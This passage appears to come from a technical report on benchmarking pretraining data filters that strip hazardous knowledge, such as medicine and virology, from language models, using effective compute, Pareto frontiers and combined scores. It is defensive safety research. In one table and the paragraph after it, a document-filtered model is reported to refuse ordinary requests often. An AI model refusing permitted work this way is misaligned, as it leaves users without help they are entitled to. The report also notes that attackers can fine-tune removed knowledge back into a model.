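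On the hazard side, some methods raise loss more directly than they remove knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested loss masking, a form of token filtering in which the model still reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. They concede that loss somewhat favors this method, because the method acts directly on loss, and they added question tests for their largest models as a fairer check. Shilov and colleagues worried that a model might have a high loss on biology merely because it gave all biology words a low probability. Before measuring loss, they trained a small correction to the overall probability of each token, so that the loss would better reflect how well the model knew when to use the words.

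### Effective compute

A rise of 0.05 in loss is hard for most readers to interpret. Shilov and colleagues note that bringing loss down from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than bringing it from 3 to 2, so equal differences in loss don't represent equal amounts of learning. Effective compute is easier to interpret because it converts the filtered model's loss into the training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.

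The conversion requires a curve of loss against compute for unfiltered models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Shilov and colleagues fitted a power law, L = αC^(−β), to unfiltered models of four sizes, with separate fits for biology, related sciences and general knowledge. Rathi and Radford interpolated between their unfiltered models on a plot with logarithmic axes.

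Take an invented series of unfiltered models with β = 0.05, tested on ordinary biology text:

| Training compute (units) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.000 | 2.898 | 2.799 | 2.704 | 2.612 |

Suppose a filtered model trained with 16 units of compute has a loss of 2.704. The unfiltered series reached that loss with 8 units. The filtered model's effective compute is therefore 8 units, half of what the developer used, even though filtering raised the loss by only 0.092, or 3.5%.

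Every doubling of compute lowers the loss by just 3.4% in this series, so undoing one doubling takes only a small rise. In general, the ratio of actual to effective compute is

C / C_eff = (L_f / L_u)^(1/β)

With β = 0.05 the exponent is 20, so a 1% rise in loss means a factor of 1.22 and a 10% rise means a factor of 6.7. The next table gives the same results in different units.

| Filtered model's loss | Rise in loss | Perplexity-ratio score | Effective compute, out of 16 | Share of actual compute |
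|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.622 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 14.8 | 93% |
| 2.662 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 10.9 | 68% |
| 2.704 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 8 | 50% |
| 3.000 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 1 | 6% |

A developer might dismiss the capability loss indicated by a perplexity-ratio score of 0.95 but would probably object to wasting a third of a training budget.

The large exponent also magnifies errors. If training the same model twice can change its loss by 0.01, effective compute is uncertain by about 7% even without filtering. The conversion also depends strongly on the slope of the line. With β = 0.1, the 3.5% rise in loss would mean a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and with β = 0.03 it would mean 3.2. Each kind of text therefore needs its own curve.

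Readings outside the range of the unfiltered series are even riskier. Rathi and Radford's largest models have about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest. In compute-optimal training, data grows in step with model size, so compute would span a roughly 900-fold range. Their headline 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text must therefore come from extending the line well below the smallest model in the series.

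The factor can also depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that a better way of dividing compute between model size and data was worth a factor of 1.75 in effective compute for models the size of GPT-2, but a factor of 4 for models the size of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. A filter's effective compute at one model size may therefore poorly predict its capability loss at another, so a benchmark should always state the size.

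Effective compute is read from the unfiltered curve, but a filtered model is on a different curve, so doubling the training of a model with half the effective compute may not restore the lost capability. If the filter has removed most of the text on a subject, extra training may help much less than the unfiltered curve suggests. Effective compute can also exceed actual compute, as it did on general knowledge for the models that Shilov and colleagues trained without biology.

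The unfiltered curve takes fairly little compute to obtain. In the invented series, training the four smaller models takes 15 units in total, slightly less than one more full-size run, and every entrant in a benchmark can use the same curve. EleutherAI has released 101 checkpoints from the pretraining stage of most of its models, and building the curve from those would take almost no compute. But a model stopped partway hasn't gone through the final lowering of its learning rate, which usually reduces loss. The checkpoint curve would therefore be too high, and using it would overstate a filtered model's effective compute and understate the capability lost to filtering.

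Effective compute also has the same weaknesses as loss. For example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* notes that smooth changes in loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. The same method works with test accuracy instead of loss if accuracy rises steadily with compute. Where small models score near chance, the curve is flat, so accuracy can't be matched to a specific amount of compute.

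### Using the same unit for both axes

The strong/strong results are an example of two axes with different units. The hazard figure below comes from the multiple-choice test, and the capability figure comes from MMLU.

| Units | Hazard removed | Capability lost | Hazard removed per unit of capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for both | 7.60 points | 1.71 points | 4.4 |
| Chance-corrected for both | 42.3% | 8.6% | 4.9 |
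| Chance-corrected hazard, capability in points | 42.3% | 1.71 points | 25 |
| Hazard in points, chance-corrected capability | 7.60 points | 8.6% | 0.9 |

When hazard and capability are measured in the same units, the filter removes between four and five times as much hazard as capability. Reporting "a 42% cut in hazardous knowledge for 1.7 points of MMLU" mixes percentages with points and makes the same filter look more than five times better. Giving the hazard reduction in points and the capability loss as a percentage makes it look like a poor trade-off.

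Chen and colleagues' comparison of hazard with natural science avoids this problem because both axes are chance-corrected, but their charts for prose and code plot a chance-corrected hazard score against a perplexity-ratio score. On the invented curve above, a fall in the prose score from 1 to 0.99 corresponds to 7% of the training compute, though it looks tiny beside a fall in hazard from 1 to 0.67. Their summary also mixes units by reporting a 33% reduction in hazard alongside "no significant drop" in capability. A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the experiment could have detected a 1% loss or only a 10% loss.

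Hazard removed and capability lost can differ in importance even when they are measured in the same units. Losing 10% of above-chance MMLU accuracy might matter more or less than removing 10% of above-chance WMDP accuracy, so adding the two into one number requires deciding how much weight to give each. Matching units only prevent the choice of scale from changing those weights unnoticed.

For question tests, the safest practice is to publish both models' raw accuracies and the accuracy expected from guessing, and to plot chance-corrected scores on both axes. For small models, effective compute is probably the better unit for both hazardous and harmless text. Publishing the losses and the unfiltered curve alongside it lets others redo the conversion.

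## Comparing filtering methods across all thresholds

A model trained on filtered data has one hazard score and one capability score, which describe the filtering method at a single threshold. Each other threshold produces another pair of scores. Plotted on two axes, the pairs form a curve that starts at the unfiltered model and runs toward lower hazard and, usually, lower capability.

When two methods are each tested at only one threshold, readers can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the methods or from how strictly each one filtered. Suppose one group reports a hazard score of 38 and a capability score of 55.5, and a second group, using a different classifier, reports 30 and 51. Neither result dominates the other. The second classifier may be better, worse or no different, because the first group might have reached 30 and 51, or even 30 and 53, by lowering its threshold.

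### Dominance between curves

Let h(A, s) and c(A, s) be the hazard and capability scores of method A at threshold s. Method A dominates method B if, for every threshold t at which B removes some but not all of the text, A has a threshold s such that

h(A, s) ≤ h(B, t) and c(A, s) ≥ c(B, t), with at least one inequality strict.

The two thresholds don't have to be the same number, since a threshold of 0.5 may remove far more text with one classifier than with another. The definition excludes the ends of the curves because every method produces the same two models there, the unfiltered model and one that has learned nothing.

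A plot of capability against hazard shows which filtering method keeps more capability at each hazard level. If method A keeps more than method B at every level, A is the better choice for anyone who cares only about hazard and capability. B might still be attractive if it takes much less compute to run.

Curves can also cross. In this invented example, A is the better method when lax and B is the better one when strict.

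| Setting | A: hazard | A: capability | B: hazard | B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 56 | 45 | 56 |
| Lax | 38 | 55.5 | 39 | 54.5 |
| Middle | 34 | 54 | 34 | 53 |
| Strict | 30 | 49 | 30 | 51 |

At a hazard of 34, A keeps one more point of capability than B, but at 30, A keeps two fewer. A developer who can accept a hazard of 34 should use A, and one who needs 30 should use B. The frontier of all the results contains the unfiltered model, A's lax and middle settings, and B's strict setting. Averaging capability over the three filtered settings would hide these differences, because both methods average 52.8 points.

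Straight lines drawn between each method's tested settings cross at a hazard score of about 32.7. That figure is a guess, because no model in the example was trained between 30 and 34, so the true crossing could be anywhere in that range. A benchmark should report the range, and its creators should train another model within it if developers are likely to want a hazard score there.

### Token filtering against document filtering

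Rathi and Radford compared two filtering methods over a range of thresholds. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with medicine as the forget domain and biology as the adjacent domain.

The comparison covers a document filter and two versions of a token filter, loss masking and removal. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces the tokens with a placeholder. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from the input. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

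Labels for single tokens are hard to get. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They found 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labeled medical. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels, because running the autoencoder over the whole training set would have taken too much compute.

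The token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages and the document classifier reached 0.941, but these scores measure different tasks, so the higher one does not indicate a better filter. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in them were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. Even a perfect document filter would therefore either delete much harmless text or leave much medical text in the data.

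Rathi and Radford set each classifier to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss, so its curve dominated over the range they tested.

Varying the share of tokens removed is a good way to spread the models along each curve, but comparing filters at the same share isn't fair, because two filters that each remove 20% of the tokens may remove very different amounts of medicine. Comparing the curves at equal medical loss avoids this problem.

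### The larger models, at one threshold each

The study's best-known numbers come from a weaker comparison. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford used only one threshold per method, chosen to maximize each classifier's F1 score. On medical text, token removal reduced the model's effective compute more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering reduced it about 30-fold. Only the 7,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating beyond the unfiltered models.

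Some of that gap could come from a difference in strictness, since a stricter document filter would presumably have scored higher than 30. The sweep at 521 million parameters is better evidence that the method itself matters, although it doesn't show how much of the 7,000 is due to the method.

On multiple-choice exams, the token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered model on two of the three medical tests. The main text reports no noticeable loss in other subjects, but according to the chart's caption, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Scores in mathematics, physics and the humanities did not fall, as expected if the biology loss came from collateral removal.

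The researchers also tested whether the models could learn to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned each chat-trained model to refuse common health queries and answer ordinary instructions, using three random seeds, then tested the fine-tuned models on new examples. In a separate experiment, they measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore a model's medical loss to the unfiltered level. They compared filtering in this experiment with RMU, which makes a trained model unlearn a subject by scrambling its internal activations.

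| Result at 1.8 billion parameters | Document filtering | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text needed to undo it, relative to RMU | 1.5 times | 3 times | 13 times |
| Refusals of medical questions | Only slightly more common than refusals of ordinary requests | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | Twice as many as the unfiltered model |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | Common | None | No notable increase |

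Models trained without toxic text are worse at recognizing it, which seems to conflict with the refusal result. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing medical questions is easier because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't, whereas toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words. A further test supports this explanation: filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but probably not to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

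Refusing ordinary requests makes the document-filtered model less useful regardless of its knowledge, and neither biology loss nor an exam would detect this drop in capability. The experiment covers only one document filter at one threshold, so a laxer filter might not cause these refusals.

### Strict thresholds and poor classifiers

Rathi and Radford also asked whether a poor classifier can still filter well if a very strict threshold trades precision for recall. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at several thresholds. As the models grew, the stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low non-medical loss.

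Their explanation is that a strict filter removes almost all of the forget domain but only part of the retain domain, and a large enough model can learn the retain domain from what is left. But stricter filters worsened performance across the board. A developer with a fixed budget would get lower capability scores, and would have to spend more on a larger model to make up the difference.

A strict threshold is a fallback for developers who can't build a better classifier. When Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove exactly 20% of the tokens, the more accurate ones gave better trade-offs. Randomly flipping some of the labels made the trade-offs much worse, and the first few errors had the largest effect.

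A filtering method can have settings besides its threshold, such as when in training the filtering starts. Rathi and Radford found that delaying filtering until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. If a method has several settings, its curve should be the frontier of the results across all combinations of them, and a fixed recipe should limit how many combinations each entrant can try.

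### Selective gradient masking

Instead of removing text, Shilov and colleagues train on everything but confine knowledge of the forget domain to a small set of parameters, which they delete afterward. They call the method selective gradient masking. In each layer of the 254-million-parameter model from their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training then treated three groups of text differently:

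- On articles labeled as biology, the model makes its predictions with all its parameters, but only the reserved ones change.
- On a small share of the other articles, training switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them.
- On all remaining text, every parameter takes part and every parameter can change.

The last group can include biology that the classifier missed. When an ordinary filter misses an article, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, the reserved parameters have already specialized in biology, so they absorb most of what the model learns from the missed article.

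Shilov and colleagues measured this absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, a 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

For Wikipedia, they compared gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives effective compute as a share of actual compute.

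| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

When capability is measured on adjacent subjects, gradient masking dominates the strict filter, and the weak filter stays on the frontier because it preserves far more chemistry and medicine. When it is measured on general knowledge, the strict filter dominates the weak one, and gradient masking is on the frontier only because it removes the most biology. The filtered models score above 100% because they received extra training on general topics.

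### Three kinds of curve on the same axes

Shilov and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that gradient masking removes more biology than either filter at any given level of retained capability. They base this on curves that run through successive checkpoints of a single training run. Studies of filtering plot at least three kinds of curve with forget loss on one axis and retain loss on the other:

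| Curve | What varies along it | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold sweep | How much text the filter removes | Model size and training length | Token and document filters at 521 million parameters |
| Training path | How far training has progressed | Filter and model size | Gradient masking on Wikipedia |
| Scaling series | Model size and amount of training | Filter | Token filtering from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters |

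Only a threshold sweep shows the choices open to a developer who has already settled on a model and a budget. Comparing methods at equal retain loss along their training paths can mean comparing a finished model with a partly trained one. In the Spanish experiment with 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the finished gradient-masked model predicted English about as well as the filtered model did 80% of the way through its training. No developer would stop the filtered run there just to match the other model's English performance. The finished models present an ordinary trade-off, since the filtered model is better at English but also retains more Spanish than the gradient-masked one.

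At every level of English ability during training, the model trained with gradient masking is worse at Spanish than the model trained on filtered data. This helps rule out the objection that gradient masking just makes a worse model, because its training path would then have followed the filtered model's path and stopped earlier.

### A map of classifier errors

Shilov and colleagues come closer to a full threshold sweep in an appendix. They describe a classifier by its true positive rate (recall) and its false positive rate, the share of harmless text it flags. They simulated classifiers across the range of both rates by mislabeling stories at random. They then trained models with filtering and with gradient masking and mapped the differences in loss.

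As its threshold drops from very high to very low, any real classifier moves across the map from the corner where it flags nothing to the opposite corner, where it flags everything. A better classifier catches more Spanish along the way for the same amount of wrongly flagged English.

Gradient masking gave a higher English loss than filtering across most of the map, especially where the classifier was accurate. It also gave a higher Spanish loss everywhere except at perfect recall, where filtering could match it. Its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. The choice between the methods thus depends on both the quality of the labels and how much capability a developer will give up.

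Benchmark organizers could train the models for a map like this once, then use the map to estimate the curve of any new classifier. The estimate would be rough, because real classifiers misjudge particular kinds of text instead of making mistakes at random. The biology filter, for example, misjudged French translation exercises. The map also doesn't hold the amount of training fixed. Every model made a single pass through its data, so models whose filters had more false positives trained on less text and used less compute.

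### Modular pretraining

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, researchers at the AI company AE Studio worked with Anthropic to extend gradient masking to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a subject's modules removes the model's knowledge of it, so one training run can replace several runs on filtered data.

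The experiment scored 800-million-parameter models by compute ratio, which is effective compute measured using the unfiltered model's checkpoints. One version labeled all the training data by subject. Another left half of it unlabeled, and the filter treated the unlabeled text as harmless.

| Method | General text, all labels | Forget domains, all labels | General text, half the labels | Forget domains, half the labels |
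|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

With complete labels, filtering is slightly ahead on both measures, though its lead on general text is within the margin of error. With half the labels missing, neither method dominates, because filtering keeps a little more general ability but GRAM removes far more of the forget domains. The filter lost about two thirds of its effect when it missed half the dangerous text, so a curve can fall steeply when recall drops.

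GRAM and selective gradient masking change how a model trains, so neither is eligible for a benchmark where only the data may differ. Organizers could still plot them as reference points. If a training method clearly beats every filter at the hazard level a developer needs, the developer should know that before picking the best filter.

### How curves change with model size

Training a model at each of many thresholds is practical only for small models, so a benchmark that does this is useful only if its results hold for larger ones. AE Studio's web page for *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives results at seven model sizes for one filter, which kept virology and removed the other three domains. The last column gives results after each model was trained further on about half a million tokens from each removed domain.

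| Parameters | General text | Forget domains | Forget domains after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 200 million | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The same filter removed a third of the effective compute on the forget domains at 50 million parameters and nearly three fifths at 5 billion, while general ability stayed close to the unfiltered model's. Testing only the smallest models would have made the filter look much less useful than it was. The AE Studio team suspects that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general features of language, which filtering doesn't remove. Larger models learn more subject-specific material.

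These ratios compare each model with an unfiltered one of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger filtered models were still better at the forget domains than the smaller ones.

Protein models show the same trend. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering significantly worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins only in their two largest models, with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. On this test, a sweep of smaller models might have shown no clear hazard reduction at any level of strictness. The hazard reduction also grew more with model size when filtering was stricter. The researchers trained each model only once and used only the two strictest filters at 3 billion parameters, so the evidence at that size is limited.

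The trend could reverse, because larger models learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses might matter more to them. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Rathi and Radford likewise suggest that filtering might improve with scale and then get worse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question.

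The measured results so far favor the optimistic view, including those from Rathi and Radford's imperfect classifiers. But AE Studio's largest model had 5 billion parameters, and its filter sorted text by source, so it missed none of the papers it was meant to remove. Filtering is most likely to go wrong when a lax filter is used on a much larger model, which none of these studies tested.

Token filtering beat document filtering at every model size Rathi and Radford tried, but the gap grew with size, and strict thresholds became more attractive. Results from small models therefore predict which method is better more reliably than they predict how much better it is or which threshold is best.

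### Choosing thresholds on a limited budget

Testing k thresholds for each of m methods takes mk + 1 training runs, since all methods share the unfiltered model. Two thresholds per method are too few to show where a curve bends, and two curves could cross between the tested thresholds unnoticed. Five thresholds per method is probably reasonable, which makes 11 runs for two methods.

Doing all 11 runs is practical at small sizes. With compute-optimal training, a 521-million-parameter model needs about a twelfth of the compute of a 1.8-billion-parameter one, so all 11 small runs together would take slightly less than one large run. Organizers could then repeat the unfiltered model and two thresholds per method at the larger size. Including the small runs, the total compute would equal about six large runs instead of 11. If the methods ranked the same at both sizes, the small sweep would be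 a fair guide to the rest of the curve. If not, the benchmark should publish both sets of results and base its ranking on the larger models.

Researchers should choose thresholds by the share of text they remove, because raw classifier scores are hard to interpret. The share of documents that the Deep Ignorance classifier removed changed fastest at thresholds close to zero, so with evenly spaced thresholds, most of the models would have had similar shares of their data removed. Researchers can estimate how much a classifier would remove at each threshold by running it on a sample of documents, without training any models.

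The share of data removed should rise by a constant factor from one threshold to the next, since the first removals tend to have the largest effect. When Maiwald and colleagues went from excluding 0.11% of the data to excluding 4.8%, they removed 42 times as many protein entries, but the damage to the 650-million-parameter model's viral predictions grew only 1.6-fold. The extra-weak filter in Deep Ignorance showed the same pattern. For a subject as common as medicine, shares of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% would cover the range that Rathi and Radford tested. For a rarer subject such as biological weapons, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% would make more sense.

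Entrants could submit a score for every document or token instead of a list of removals. Organizers would then set the thresholds, so no entrant could choose only the setting that makes its method look best. Organizers should also reserve one or two runs for each method, because methods that remove equal shares of text may produce hazard scores that barely overlap. The rules should state in advance how those runs will be used, for example to fill the widest gap in hazard between neighboring results.

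## Single combined scores compared with frontiers

Once a benchmark has settled its measures, units and thresholds, each filter entered has a hazard score and a capability score. Organizers can merge the two into one number that ranks the filters, or publish both and mark the Pareto frontier. Any formula that merges them contains an exchange rate, the amount of capability loss that it treats as equal to one unit of hazard reduction. Most of the disagreement is about whether organizers should set that rate for everyone.

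### The case for one number

A developer eventually has to pick one filter and decide how much capability to give up. Supporters of a single score can fairly object that a frontier only postpones this decision, but developers in different positions have good reasons to decide differently. A company that hosts its model can screen requests and withdraw the model later, while a company that releases the weights can do neither. O'Brien and colleagues call later users' freedom to modify such models the defining challenge of open-weight safety. The company that releases the weights should probably accept a larger capability loss, so a score with one fixed exchange rate between capability and safety can't suit both.

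Software that tries hundreds of filter settings also needs a single score to maximize, and a contest with prizes needs one to pick a winner. The drawback is that entrants then optimize for the formula, including its flaws. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a contest in unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The leading entries beat existing methods, but the organizers caution that entrants had tuned them to the contest's metric, while researchers may have designed the older methods for other purposes.

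Readers will weigh the capability and safety scores against each other even without a formula, often carelessly, and a published formula can at least be criticized. That is a good reason to publish a formula alongside the two scores, but not in place of them.

### The case for a frontier

A combined score has to set an exchange rate between points of WMDP accuracy and points of MMLU. No rate is agreed on, because neither test measures how much harm or good a model would do, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which rate was used. A frontier needs no rate between its two axes, but an axis that averages several tests still depends on one. The equal-weight capability average for the Deep Ignorance models treats a point of LAMBADA as equal to a point of MMLU, which few people would defend if asked directly. A frontier removes only the rate between hazardous knowledge and general capability,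 though that is probably the one people disagree about most.

A frontier also lets different users choose different points. This matters only if changing the exchange rate between capability and safety changes which filter scores best, and organizers can check whether it does. On the Deep Ignorance models, the same filter scores best at rates that differ by a factor of 300.

The most practical argument for reporting safety and capability scores separately is that readers can use them to calculate any combined score, but can't recover them from a combined score alone.

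### Five rules on the Deep Ignorance models

Let c be a model's MMLU score and h its hazard average, both in percent. On EleutherAI's published scores, three of the six models are on the frontier of these two measures. The last column shows how many MMLU points each one loses per point of reduction in h, compared with the model in the row above.

| Model | h | c | MMLU given up per hazard point |
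|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.66 | 44.92 | – |
| Strong/weak | 30.38 | 44.82 | 0.011 |
| Strong/strong | 29.90 | 43.21 | 3.35 |

The first step is almost free and the second is expensive. A rule therefore picks strong/strong only if its exchange rate is above roughly 3.35 in this region. The five rules set their rates in different ways:

| Rule | Formula | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | c − w × h | w everywhere |
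| Ratio | c / h | c / h |
| Capability floor | Lowest h among models with c ≥ f | Unlimited above the floor, zero at it |
| Hazard ceiling | Highest c among models with h ≤ m | Zero below the ceiling, unlimited above it |
| Hypervolume, for one model | (r − h) × (c − k) | (c − k) / (r − h) |

With a **weighted sum**, the unfiltered model scores highest if w is below about 0.011, strong/weak scores highest from there to about 3.35, and strong/strong scores highest above that. Someone would therefore choose strong/weak whether they valued a hazard point at a fiftieth of an MMLU point or at three MMLU points. The weight is only meaningful with its units, because a w of 1 in percentage points is the same rule as a w of 0.74 when both scores are shares of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy.

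A **ratio** of MMLU to hazard has no weight to set, but it still implies an exchange rate between the two scores, equal to the ratio itself. The ratio is 1.48 for strong/weak and 1.45 for strong/strong. Subtracting 25 from both scores first, to allow for guessing, gives 3.68 and 3.72, which reverses the order. The corrected ratio also becomes unstable as hazard approaches chance. Strong/strong with circuit breaking scores 39.45 on MMLU and averages 25.56 on hazard, so its corrected ratio is about 26. At a hazard average of 24.9, the ratio would be negative and the safest model would rank last.

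The product of the share of hazard removed and the share of capability kept handles extreme cases better. It is zero for using no filter, which removes no hazard, and zero for removing every document, which keeps no capability. It is 0.63 for strong/weak and 0.61 for strong/strong.

A **capability floor** selects the model with the lowest hazard among those that reach a minimum MMLU score. All six models meet a floor of 43, so strong/strong is selected. A floor of 44 excludes it, and strong/weak is selected instead. Only the unfiltered model meets a floor of 44.9. Among models that meet the floor, even the smallest fall in hazard outweighs any loss of MMLU.

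A **hazard ceiling** of 35 selects strong/weak, and a ceiling of 30 selects strong/strong. A ceiling of 29 selects nothing, which a developer with a firm safety requirement would want to know. Choosing the ceiling is difficult because nobody has established which WMDP score is safe.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the area of the region that a set of results dominates, out to a reference point with hazard r and capability k. For one model, the region is a rectangle. The product rule above is the same calculation with the unfiltered model's hazard and chance-level MMLU as the reference point, divided by a constant. The winner depends on where that point is:

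| Reference hazard | Reference MMLU | Strong/weak | Strong/strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 190.7 | 183.9 |
| 32 | 25 | 32.1 | 38.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 431.2 | 436.4 |

With MMLU's reference at 25, the top-ranked model changes at a hazard reference of about 35.8. When the hazard reference is close to the models' own hazard scores, small differences between those scores weigh heavily in the combined score. Setting k at zero instead of at chance is an easy mistake, and here it changes which model ranks first.

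Hypervolume is more useful for scoring a whole set of results. With the reference point at 40 and 25, the three frontier models cover an area of 199.4. Strong/weak alone covers 190.7 of that, strong/strong adds 8.7, and the unfiltered model adds 0.03. All three count equally as frontier points, but the unfiltered model's 0.10-point lead on MMLU adds almost nothing to the hypervolume.

It can also score a filtering method across all its thresholds. In the earlier invented example of two crossing curves, with a reference hazard of 45 and a reference capability of 25, method A covers an area of 425.5 and method B covers 421. Moving the reference hazard to 36 puts B ahead, by 160 to 154, because B is better at strict settings. This comparison requires the same number of training runs for each method, since each extra undominated result adds area.

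### Filters that no weighted sum selects

A weighted sum can never select some results on the frontier, whatever the weight. Take three invented filters:

| Filter | Hazard | Capability | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 46 | 31 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

None of the three dominates another. B beats A only if w is below 0.6 and beats C only if w is above 1.4, so it never beats both. This is because B lies below the straight line from A to C on a plot of capability against hazard. At B's hazard of 30, the line is at a capability of 50, four points above B. A weighted sum gives every point on the line from A to C a score between those of A and C. B scores lower than the point directly above it, so it also scores lower than the better of A and C.

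This also happens in the Deep Ignorance results. On the frontier of cloze hazard and the four-test capability average, weak/strong lies below the line from strong/strong to weak/weak. It beats strong/strong only for weights below 0.92 and weak/weak only for weights above 2.09, so no weight makes it score higher than both.

Whether this is a fault depends on what developers want. A developer who would always trade capability for lower hazard at the same rate loses nothing by ignoring B. One who can't accept a hazard score above 30 should choose B, which is the model that a ceiling of 30 selects. Hypervolume with a reference point at a hazard of 45 and a capability of 35 also selects B, which scores 165 while the other two score 125 each.

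### Whether mixing two models reaches the line

A company that hosts both A and C could send each question to one of them at random. With equal odds, the service would average 30 on hazard and 50 on capability, which dominates B, so B would be unnecessary if such mixtures were acceptable. Other odds would give the other points on the line between A and C.

But average accuracy understates the danger from a persistent user. Someone who asks the same question ten times has a 99.9% chance of reaching C at least once. Assigning each account permanently to one model only forces that person to open more accounts. It makes more sense to route users by trust than at random. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could let it consult databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is serving trusted users.

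Mixing does not work when the weights are released. If a developer publishes both models, anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge can download C, so the release has the same hazard and capability as C alone. Packaging the two models with a random switch doesn't help, because users can remove the switch.

Merging two models into one set of weights avoids that problem, but the merged model's scores may not lie on the line. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a contest entry that merged two specialized unlearned models to get a more balanced one. The entry came second but did very badly on a test of whether an attacker could detect traces of the removed text.

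Weakening the filter doesn't reliably produce a model on the sloping line between two frontier results either, because the filter's effect can fall faster than its recall, as it did in AE Studio's experiment. Charts for open-weight developers should therefore join frontier results with steps rather than sloping lines, because steps show only what a tested model achieved.

### What a frontier leaves undecided

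A frontier does not rank the results on it or show how close the other results are to it. With a weighted sum at w = 1, weak/weak scores 13.4 and strong/strong scores 13.3, so a developer with that exchange rate would slightly prefer weak/weak. Of the two, however, only strong/strong is on the frontier, because strong/weak dominates weak/weak.

Another weakness is that a frontier can include useless extremes, such as a model that guesses every answer, unless organizers set a capability floor.

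Frontiers also fill up as organizers add measures. Suppose ten entrants have independent random scores with no ties. Sort them from safest to most hazardous. The safest is always on a two-axis frontier. The second safest is on it if it is more capable than the first, which has a probability of 1/2, and the kth safest is on it if it is the most capable of the first k, with a probability of 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is

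1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

For a third axis, the same reasoning replaces each 1/k with the expected size of a two-axis frontier of k entrants, divided by k. Repeating the step gives the rest:

| Number of axes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number on the frontier, out of ten | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.9 |

If six models had independent scores on six axes, the expected number on the frontier would be 5.6. Keeping all the Deep Ignorance tests separate put all six models on the frontier, so this is hardly evidence that each filter has strengths of its own. Real scores aren't independent, and frontiers are larger when safer models tend to be less capable and smaller when the same models do well on everything.

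### Exchange rates taken from the entrants

Other benchmarks have tried most of these rules. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) lists three for search systems: cap the cost and rank by accuracy, set a minimum accuracy and rank by cost, or weight everything into one score. For the third it tries out the Dynascore, which comes from *Dynaboard* (2021), a platform for testing language models. The Dynascore of model x is

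Σ w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M)

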